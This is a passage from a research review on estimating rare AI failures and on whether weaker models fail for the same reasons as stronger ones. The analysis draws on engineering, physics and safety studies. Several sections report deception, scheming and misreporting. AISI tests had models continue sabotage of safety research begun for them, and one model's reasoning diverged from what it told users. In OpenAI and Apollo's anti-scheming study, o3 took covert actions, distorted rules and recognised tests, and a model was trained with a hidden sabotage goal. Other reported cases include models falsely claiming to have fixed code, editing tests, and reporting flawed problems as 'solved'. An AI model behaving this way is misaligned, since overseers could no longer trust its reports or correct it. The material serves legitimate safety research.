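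Low overlap doesn't prove that the causes differ either. Two programs can differ in wording and contain the same mistake, so someone has to read them. The few failures that the researcher already has are useful for this comparison. If all ten of the stronger model's failures involve mistakes that also appear in the amplified sample, other kinds of mistake probably account for less than 26% of its failures. If several don't, the amplified sample is missing important kinds of mistake.

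An amplified model is a weaker model, much like the earlier, less robust agents that testers sometimes learn from. Its advantage is that researchers can calculate how likely the original model is to write the same text.

### Copying promising beginnings

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and run it more often from beginnings that look likely to lead to failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt a physics method for this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many runs, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely they look to fail. They then copy runs in small groups and drop runs from large ones, adjusting the runs' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

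Suppose 1,000 runs reach the first pause, and ten of them look risky. The researcher replaces them all with 500 copies drawn from the risky ten and 500 drawn from the rest. The risky group still represents 1% of all runs, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of the risky copies fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average however the researcher groups the runs, because the original model generated every token.

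But the method is inefficient when runs are grouped poorly. On a story-writing task with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, grouping runs at random did worse than direct sampling. The best grouping method sorted early text by the model's activations and later text by a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, a similar grouping method had average errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The failure rates for these requests were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the test provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

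The approach suits research into causes because the unmodified model produces every failure. But the 50 failures in the example start from at most ten beginnings. If they all start from the same one, they are closer to 50 replays of a single failure than to 50 separate cases. They can show what usually follows that beginning, but not how many other beginnings lead to failure.

The copying method is also more accurate when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, estimates that reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method were as much as 58% too low. Estimates from three of the four versions of the copying method were off by no more than about 6%. An altered model tuned to produce one kind of failure tends to leave out similar kinds.

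### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

If some prompts fail much more often than others, a researcher can get plenty of failures by running the riskiest ones repeatedly. Jones and colleagues use such prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt when a model has many more users. They estimate the failure probability p of each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

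For example, suppose the top prompt in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the top prompt in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the top prompt in 10,000 will fail about 5% of the time and the top prompt in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assumed that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set, so their forecasts don't account for users who change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

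Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecasts tend to be too high. Even if the true line is straight, fitting it to the ten highest scores overestimates the worst case on average, for almost any test set and deployment sizes a developer would choose. Overestimating is fairly safe. The dangerous case is a test set that happens to miss a rare type of failure.

In one simple game, a program had to reach a goal without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 such layouts on average and a deployment about three, so about 86% of test sets would have none, while about 95% of deployments would have at least one. A line fitted to easy layouts can't predict what happens on the trap-filled ones. In an example from a second game, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The forecast chance that it would reveal the password on the riskiest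 prompt was 35%, but the actual figure was 93%.

The riskiest prompts in the test set provide real failures from an unaltered model, but only of the types that the set contains, which limits a researcher who wants to study causes. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. That is useful to a developer, but it changes the model whose failures the researcher wanted to explain.

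Researchers can also search for risky prompts in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, make small changes to them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each of three rounds and 30% of the final prompts fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. An ordinary search for prompts that break a model also finds failures, but doesn't show how common they are. Their method works without access to the model's internals. The rates apply only to artificial prompts made by a separate model, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

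### Starting partway through a failure

The most drastic way to make a failure common is to begin it for the model. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on four Claude models acting as researchers inside an AI company. No model began to sabotage the research unprompted in any of the 297 scenarios, according to AISI. The automated grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers judged the flags to be mistakes.

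AISI then had a separate model write realistic records of sabotage, including reasoning, and cut them off at various points. Each tested model received one of these records as its own history and continued from there.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued from histories that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Without these histories, there would have been no sabotage to study.

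The 7% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research. If s stands for a possible beginning, the rate of spontaneous sabotage is

Σ P(s) × P(sabotage | s)

where P(s) is the probability that the tested model itself produces that beginning. The continuation test measures the second factor but takes its beginnings from another model. In effect, it is importance sampling without the weights. If Mythos Preview would almost never write such a beginning, its 7% contributes almost nothing to the spontaneous rate. It could still matter in practice, because one AI agent may take over a task from another.

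Starting sabotage and continuing it can also have different causes. A model might start sabotage because it objects to the research, but continue someone else's because it tends to stay consistent with its history. UK AISI says it is unclear how starting and continuing are related.

A low continuation rate is also hard to interpret because the model may notice that it didn't write its history. In a similar test, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*) gave models records of misconduct and then asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 said no in 88% of cases. It may have recognised that the messages weren't its own, or it may tend to disown bad behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records of serious misconduct by the model itself for comparison. On harmless questions about preferences, Opus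 4.5 never disowned its own text, but it identified only 9% to 35% of inserted text that contradicted its views. It often returned to its usual answer without saying that anything was wrong.

To find out whether continued and spontaneous sabotage share causes, researchers could first cut the histories just before the sabotage begins and let the tested model continue from there many times. If it never begins sabotage, the continuation test measures its behavior in a situation that only the other model created. If it sometimes does, researchers can restart it from the points where it began and compare how often it continues its own sabotage with how often it continues the other model's. As a control, they should also give it harmless histories by the other model and see whether it departs from those too.

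A stronger check is to change a suspected cause and measure how often the model starts sabotage and how often it continues it. AISI's scenarios already vary whether the research threatens the tested model's continued operation. Suppose removing this threat makes the model less likely to continue sabotage. If the threat also causes the model to start sabotage, removing it should reduce the number of spontaneous starts too. Researchers would need a setting in which the model starts sabotage often enough to count, and they could look for one by copying promising beginnings. If removing the threat affects only continuation, they have learned why the model continues sabotage but not why it would start.

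## Why might a stronger model fail for different reasons than a weaker one?

Researchers deliberately built the altered models in the last section to be weaker. It is easier to use an existing weaker model, such as last year's version, and assume it fails for the same reasons as its successor. Whether that is true depends on how much each cause of failure shrank as the models improved.

If every failure has exactly one cause, a model's failure rate is the sum of the rates at which the separate causes produce failures. An improvement multiplies each of these rates r by its own factor s, the fraction that remains:

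weaker model's failure rate = r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub> + …

stronger model's failure rate = s<sub>A</sub>r<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>r<sub>B</sub> + …

Suppose an improvement cuts cause A a thousandfold but cause B only by half.

| | Cause A | Cause B | Total | Share due to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Stronger model | 0.0099% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 83% |

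A researcher who collected 100 failures from the weaker model would see one from cause B on average, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. They might explain cause A completely and still account for only 17% of the stronger model's failures.

The change in the mix depends only on the ratio between the two factors. Here s<sub>B</sub> is 500 times s<sub>A</sub>, so the odds that a failure comes from B rather than A rise 500-fold, from 1:99 to about 5:1. If both causes had shrunk a thousandfold, the mix would have stayed the same, and the weaker model would be an excellent guide to why the stronger one fails.

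The weaker model also produces twice as many B failures per run as the stronger one. In 5,000 runs, it would produce about five B failures and 495 A failures. If the researcher mistook 2% of the A failures for B failures, about two thirds of the supposed B failures would be A failures.

### Why some causes shrink more than others

Developers mostly remove the failures they see. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that software testing tends to first remove the faults that cause frequent failures. They cite a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

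If a developer makes 1,000 test runs and eliminates every cause that appears at least once, the rarer causes will often escape.

| Failure rate of the cause | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

After testing, the failure rate a cause contributes is, on average, its original rate multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. This is highest for causes that occur about once in 1,000 runs, because more common causes rarely escape detection and rarer ones produce few failures.

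Developers can't delete a single fault from a language model, so they have to rely on training examples, and what the model learns from them may not carry over to new situations. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a Llama 3.2 model that worked with customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. If larger models behave the same way, safety training will reduce failures most on the kinds of tasks that developers included in it.

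As models become more capable, they also tend to stop making errors of knowledge before they stop making errors of judgement. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested models on questions about teaching, and experts labelled the main reason for each error. Failures of recall and perception made up 46.6% of the errors of a model small enough to run on one chip, but less than 6% of a leading model's. The share of errors caused by poor teaching judgement, such as misdiagnosing a learner's difficulty, was 17.3% for the small model and 52.0% for the leading one.

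These figures are shares, so they don't show that the leading model made more errors of judgement. If it made a third as many errors in total, it made errors of judgement about as often as the small model. Whatever the totals were, recall and perception errors shrank more than 23 times as much as errors of judgement. Gaps in subject knowledge remained the largest category at every level, with 32% to 40% of errors.

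An early failure can also prevent a later one by ending the run first, which the simple sum of causes leaves out. In a task with two stages, the weaker model might fail the first stage in half its runs and the stronger one in 1%. If both fail the second stage in 10% of the runs that reach it, second-stage failures occur in 5% of the weaker model's runs and 9.9% of the stronger model's, even though the two are equally good at that stage.

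*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that in data analysis, stronger models made fewer early mistakes, such as matching a correct equation to the wrong variables, but errors in carrying out the method or describing how variables were related persisted. Similarly, when models translated spatial puzzles in *DecompSR* (2025), smaller ones more often made syntax errors, while larger ones tended to make errors of meaning.

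*Composition Collapse* (2026) checks that a model reliably knows each fact before asking a question that combines them. Three base models were reliable on fewer than 15% of the facts, so they almost never knew everything a question required. Models with further training passed the check more often but still got some of the combined questions wrong. A model can therefore fail a question because it lacks a fact, while another fails the same question because it can't combine the facts it has.

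New abilities make new failures possible, such as the attacks that only practical obstacles had prevented in AISI's simulated exercises. If the stronger model in the example also fails from a new cause, C, in 0.05% of runs, then C accounts for 45% of its failures. The researcher would never find C among the weaker model's failures, however many they collected.

A stronger model's failures are hard to anticipate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested how safely two models acted as agents. Technical failures and incorrect tool use were so frequent that the testers struggled to judge how safe the agents would be if they became more capable.

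Some causes of failure may not shrink as models become more capable. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They worry that as greater capability reduces other sources of error towards zero, a badly specified objective would cause most of the errors that remain. If training rewarded a model for passing tests rather than for repairing the program, greater capability alone wouldn't remove the incentive to edit the tests. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their experiments don't test the prediction.

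### The same weakness at a lower rate

Some causes of failure probably also carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, because developers train both on overlapping parts of the internet, with similar network designs and similar kinds of human feedback. A weakness that comes from these shared sources may remain in a stronger model but cause fewer failures.

For example, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a whole problem when they could solve each of its steps separately. In the Llama 3 family, this rate fell from 72% for the version with one billion parameters to 39% for the version with 405 billion. The rate shrank by a little under half, much like cause B, and didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions.

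Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

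That last finding is less helpful for transfer because it concerns pairs of strong models. The regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues implies that two models from different companies agree about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy. If one model is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below, the predicted agreement is about 58%.

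Wrong answer keys could explain some of the trend. Suppose 2% of the questions have a wrong key, and two models' real errors are unrelated. If each model actually gets half of the questions wrong, they will give the same answer on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each actually gets a tenth wrong, that figure rises to 69%, because on many of those questions both models gave the correct answer and the key was wrong.

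*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of models. Like Fleiss' kappa, its measure counts only agreement beyond chance, which here is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers train them on similar examples.

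The evidence on network design was mixed. Among base models, two Falcon models with different designs were more similar to each other than to models from other companies. Among instruction-trained models, however, the Falcon model with the standard design was more similar to Llama and Mistral models with the same design (0.17 and 0.16) than to the other Falcon model (0.11).

Models can make similar errors without sharing a weakness. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three developers' models forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, so any surprising event pushed all three errors in the same direction. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even if 50% was the correct probability each time.

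### Learning from less robust agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) contains an early and unusually clear statement of the transfer assumption. The agents it studied had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. Training a humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes (runs), and by the end a typical one fell only once in about 110,000. Earlier versions had fallen far more often, so Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a predictor.

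The predictor estimated f(x, θ), the probability that agent θ fails when it starts in situation x, such as on a particular track or in a particular posture. To explain why this could work, they described an idealised case:

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ)

Here g depends only on the situation and h only on the agent. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples for learning g. The predictor can get h badly wrong and still find failures, because the riskiest situations are the same for every agent.

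Uesato and colleagues repeatedly drew a batch of random situations and ran the final agent in the one that the predictor rated riskiest. In the median case, they found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid (about 33 episodes instead of 110,000). The early failures helped predict where the final agent would fail, but the researchers didn't examine whether the causes were the same.

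Uesato and colleagues warned that the approach would be insufficient if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of the earlier agents. They also replayed the exact situations that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid agents never fell in these replays but still fell in other situations. It had learned to handle the cases it had trained on but still had the underlying weakness.

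With two causes, the formula becomes

f(x, θ) = g<sub>A</sub>(x)h<sub>A</sub>(θ) + g<sub>B</sub>(x)h<sub>B</sub>(θ)

This reduces to the simpler formula only if both causes shrink by the same factor or create the same pattern of risk across situations. Suppose cause A in the earlier example affects 10% of inputs and cause B affects a different 1%.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Weaker model's failure rate | Stronger model's failure rate |
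|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by A | 10% | 99% | 0.099% |
| Affected by B | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Others | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Using a predictor trained on the weaker model, the researcher would examine the inputs affected by A. The stronger model fails only about 1.7 times as often on those inputs as on random ones, compared with 83 times as often on the inputs affected by B.

### Tests that could tell the accounts apart

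Researchers can run the weaker model on the inputs that made the stronger one fail. With the rates in the table, the weaker model would fail in about 25% of these runs. If both causes had shrunk by the same factor, it would fail in about 98%. Both figures are well above the weaker model's overall failure rate of 10%, so to tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure how much the failures overlap, not just whether they overlap more than chance would predict.

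Researchers can also try the same repair on both models. A new instruction that eliminated cause A would prevent 99% of the weaker model's failures. It would also prevent 99% of the stronger model's failures if every cause had become rarer by the same proportion, but in the example it would prevent only 17%. If the stronger model's failures recur reliably when replayed, trying the repair on ten of them should usually be enough to tell which of these two cases applies.

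But the repair has to be specific to one cause. Removing permission to change the test files would stop both models from editing them, whatever their reasons, so it wouldn't show whether those reasons were the same.

A third test is to follow the mix of causes across a series of models. Suppose the improvement in the example took three generations, and failures from each cause fell by a constant factor each generation.

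| Model | Failure rate | Share due to B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1% |
| Second | 1.1% | 7% |
| Third | 0.16% | 39% |
| Fourth | 0.06% | 83% |

The odds that a failure has cause B rather than cause A rise about eightfold with each generation. If that trend continued, researchers could predict the fourth model's mix of causes by collecting enough failures from the first two models, when failures are still easy to collect. They couldn't predict a cause that depends on a new ability.

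The models in such a series should come from one developer, because the mix also varies for reasons unrelated to strength. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) found that, on the same benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors and Mixtral 8x22B to computational errors. The recorded failures also need checking, because grading errors don't become less frequent as the model improves. If a grader wrongly flagged 0.05% of correct runs, those false failures would look almost exactly like cause B.

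### Failing together for different reasons

Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and that comparing models' mistakes can therefore indicate whether their mechanisms are alike. But models with different mechanisms can also fail on the same inputs.

Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make systems safer by running several independently written programs side by side. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied 27 programs written separately at two universities from the same specification. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than expected by chance. Sometimes the programmers had made equivalent errors. In other cases, apparently different errors in different parts of the solution caused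 failures on the same unusual inputs.

A model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explains why even unrelated programs tend to fail together. If d(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, then for two independently written programs

P(both fail) = (E[d(x)])² + Var(d(x))

The first term is the overlap expected if every input were equally difficult. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If all inputs were equally hard, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of them. Because difficulty varies, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

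Two language models could edit the same test file, which contains an obvious mistake, for different reasons. The weaker model might confuse the test file with the program it is supposed to repair, while the stronger model might recognise the mistake and correct it without asking. Labelling the files more clearly would stop only the weaker model.

Two models giving the same wrong answer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than both missing the same question, especially if many wrong answers are possible. If two models guess on a question with four options and both miss it, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. If both answer 360 to an arithmetic problem whose answer is 690, coincidence is unlikely, though they may still have reached 360 by different steps.

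Two models can share a failure mechanism even if they fail on different inputs. If the same weakness makes each model fail at random in one run in 1,000, they will rarely fail on the same input. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers have to identify the step that leads to failure in the weaker model, find the same step in the stronger one, and check that changing it prevents failures in both.

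## What have comparisons of weaker and stronger models found?

Several research groups have compared how weaker and stronger models fail at the same tasks, with mixed results. In engineering and physics, the stronger models' failures often looked different from the weaker models'. But models of different sizes from the same family made much the same mix of errors. None of the groups traced a single failure mechanism from a weaker model to a stronger one, so the evidence from inside the models is indirect.

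### Impossible engineering problems

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. The two problems in each pair differ in one number or assumption, which makes one of them physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version gives a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the impossible version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downward.

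The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model missed an impossible problem if it gave every required answer without reporting "cannot solve". Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the misses, because two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million, and a separate program confirmed that the impossible problems were impossible in three of the five problem families.

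The table shows the results for six Claude models.

| Model | Impossible problems missed, out of 30 | What the misses looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | Both stated the flaw |
| Fable 5.1 | 3 | All stated the flaw |
| Opus 5 | 7 | All stated the flaw |
| Opus 4.8 | 23 | 9 showed no check, 8 stated the flaw, 6 checked but drew the wrong conclusion |
| Sonnet 5 | 27 | 14 checked but drew the wrong conclusion |
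| Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 21 showed no check |

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge contradicted the mechanics, ignored the gauge, and gave the right answers for a beam whose end had lifted. An engineer reading the reply would notice the correction, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the structured answer that software would process.

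Opus 5 had already checked whether the problem made sense in all seven of its misses. Opus 4.8 also stated the flaw in eight of its misses, but in five of those it went on to give numbers for a state that can't exist. Someone who studied only Haiku 4.5 might instead conclude that models need to check whether a problem makes sense.

The 12 misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Eight came from the contradictory-gauge family of problems, where ignoring one reading is a natural way to resolve the contradiction. AI raters classified the replies, and no human expert checked their labels. Yang and Wang also settled on the three categories after seeing where the raters disagreed. They therefore treat the classification as exploratory.

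On 20 simpler pairs, the same three models missed 23 of the impossible problems in total and stated the flaw in only 11 of those misses. Among the seven models that were best at solving the difficult problems, 25 of 43 misses on the simpler pairs showed no sign of a check. The stronger models still accepted false premises without question, but on different problems.

When Yang and Wang repeated the main test about a day later, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible problems, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. They couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its results vary that much. Nobody classified the 18 new misses, so the description of how Opus 5 fails is based only on the seven misses from its first run.

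Overlap between failing inputs can also mislead, because a weaker model that fails on almost every input will fail on most of the inputs that a stronger model fails on, whatever the causes. The paired results for the two Opus models imply that Opus 4.8 missed six of the seven problems that Opus 5 missed. But Opus 4.8 missed 23 of the 30 problems overall, so it would miss an average of five or six in any seven chosen at random.

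### One repair for both models

In the repeat test, Yang and Wang also tried a possible fix on both older and newer models. They changed the answer format by replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Rejected with "cannot solve" | Rejected with "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
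| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The new format prevented nearly all the failures in both older and newer models. It may have given all four a suitable way to report a flaw that they had lacked before. It may also have prompted Opus 4.8 to look for a flaw, since most of that model's misses in the first test didn't mention one. Because the format could have fixed either problem, its success doesn't show that the models failed for the same reason. It also reduced the number of valid problems solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

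A follow-up study, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), separated the ability to detect a flaw from the decision to report it. It gave 12 models beams and spinning disks with loads or speeds that exceeded the physical limit by a known amount, and separately asked each model to calculate such limits. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the limits with median errors of no more than 0.014%, yet each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams. They accepted some with loads 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse.

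The wording of the request was one cause of the errors. When asked only whether a load or speed was possible in a new set of designs, Opus 5 rejected all 20 impossible beams and all 20 impossible disks, and accepted all 40 valid designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested only on the beams, also made no mistakes. Both models had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full set of answers.

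In the main test, the three models accepted 74 impossible designs. Of these replies, 27 stated the violation or gave a limit below the given load or speed. Another 29 answered for a different design, such as a beam with a stronger section at the support, and the other 18 showed no sign of checking the limit. All 27 replies in the first group came from the two Claude Opus models, one older and one newer. Gemini was just as good at the valid problems but failed in other ways, so the developer may matter as much as the model's strength.

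Some of the beam problems were arguably solvable, because the text didn't say which of two beam sections determined the strength at the support. Under the more generous reading, 14 of the 20 impossible beams could carry their loads. When Yang and Wang stated the rule, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of the 20, and in 13 of those replies it said the load was impossible.

### Errors in quantum field theory

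A much broader comparison, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging from graduate courses to early research. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers into four kinds. The last column of the table combines the published share of each kind with the models' scores. Those scores imply average failure rates of about 33% for the weaker half (19 models) and 5% for the stronger half (20 models).

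| Kind of error | Share of failures, weaker half | Share of failures, stronger half | Fall in the rate of this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 47.2% | 23.4% | 13-fold |
| Mistake in calculation | 18.6% | 21.6% | 6-fold |
| Familiar result used in place of the right one | 13.4% | 23.4% | 4-fold |
| Requested answer not given in the requested form | 20.8% | 31.5% | 4-fold |

Every kind of error became rarer, but by different factors, so the mix of causes changed, as in the model described in the last section. Liu and colleagues say that conceptual errors dominate among weaker models and become "uncommon" among stronger ones. Conceptual errors did fall to about 1% of the stronger models' answers, but they still account for nearly a quarter of those models' failures, so a researcher couldn't ignore them.

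Some of the stronger models' errors resemble the missed engineering flaw with the contradictory gauge, where the model worked out what it needed but reported something else. In one problem, Kimi K3 derived the correct expression for a conserved charge, then multiplied it by a constant to match the textbook convention, although the problem had specified a different convention.

The largest category of failures among the stronger models comes partly from the test's rules. For example, Sonnet 5 found both correct solutions to one problem but didn't put them in the required box, so the judge marked it wrong. A researcher interested in physics would want to remove such cases before comparing the rest. That would leave few failures to study, because the stronger half of the models produced only about 75 in total, about 18 of them conceptual.

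Three physicists agreed with the judge on 98% of 60 decisions about whether an answer was correct, but they didn't check how the judge classified errors. The weaker and stronger models also failed on different problems. If the strongest models fail only on the hardest problems, some of the change in the mix of errors may come from the problems rather than the models. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare both groups' errors on the problems that the stronger models failed.

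### Before and after safety training

The models in the physics study differ in size, age and developer. Researchers can make a narrower comparison by testing one model before and after safety training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, which tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 to consult written rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions here are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information relevant to the task.

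OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training to reduce scheming lowered the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had designed independently of the training.

Some serious failures remained. In some, the model took a covert action without considering the rules in its written reasoning, and in others it discussed the rules but took the action anyway. Very rarely, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

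These descriptions don't show that the causes had changed. The original o3 hadn't learned the rules, so it had no opportunity to misrepresent them. If the trained model never mentions the rules in a run, the failure may be an old one that the training didn't fix. Even when it twists a rule to justify itself, which the original model couldn't do, its motive could be old. Researchers could check by giving the original model the same situations and comparing its reasons for the covert action with the trained model's.

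In another experiment, the researchers created a known cause of failure by training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor model. They then gave it the training against covert actions. This largely suppressed the goal, but further adversarial testing still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. The same cause had survived in the safer model and produced fewer failures. The result may not apply to goals that arise during ordinary training, and the researchers didn't teach the model to resist the second round of training.

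The measured improvement may also be larger than the real one, because some of it could come from the model recognising tests more often. The share of runs in which o3 mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers found that o3 took more covert actions when they removed such remarks from its reasoning, and fewer when they added them. The failures that remain in the tests could therefore be unrepresentative of those in ordinary use.

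On conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical case is a model that claims to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI cautions that it measured deception differently here and doesn't fully understand why the drop was smaller. One possibility is that the training greatly reduced one kind of deception and only halved another. If so, a researcher who looked only at the first set of tests would miss the kind that users still encounter often.

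### Shared inputs, shared answers and shared kinds of error

Other studies look for what models' failures have in common. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed, mainly by which of 18 models failed them. The study then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups without it, and predicted which groups it would mostly fail based on the most similar remaining model. The predictions had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models.

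This shows that similar models tend to fail on the same groups of questions, but not whether they gave the same wrong answers or failed for the same reasons. The models left out were also no stronger than the strongest of the others. Saban does not claim that groups built from small models would describe much stronger ones, and cites earlier work in which predictions got worse when researchers tried this.

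Some of the shared failures may not be real. The published counts imply that all four leading models failed 453 of 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. On HumanEval, a similar set, all four failed four of 164 tasks. The MBPP failures are more likely to come from a fault in the tests or in how the models received the tasks than from a shared weakness in basic Python.

Shared wrong answers are more informative. The results of Kim, Garg and colleagues, described in the last section, imply that when a fairly strong and a fairly weak model both get a four-option question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 58% of the time. Two models would agree this often if they made the same error in about 37% of cases and guessed independently among the three wrong options in the rest.

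But these percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. If a weaker model fails 40% of questions and a stronger one fails 2%, they can share at most one in 20 of the weaker model's failures. A researcher who picks one of the weaker model's failures at random will therefore usually be studying a question the stronger model gets right. Even when both models give the same wrong answer, they may have reached it through different mechanisms.

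In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of mistake that small and much larger models make on mathematics problems. They collected wrong answers from three small models and one much larger model in each of the Qwen and Llama families, had a language model label the mistakes, and ranked the kinds of mistake by frequency.

| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Kinds shared between the two top tens |
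|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 72 billion | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 billion | Qwen, 72 billion | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 to 7 billion | Llama, 70 billion | 0.43 | 4 |

The small models were a good guide to which mistakes the large model in the same family made most often, but a poor guide across families. The within-family result contrasts with the physics results, where the mix of errors changed considerably between weaker and stronger models. One reason may be that the physics study combined models with different training, whereas models of different sizes in one family usually share much of theirs. The studies also used different labels and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

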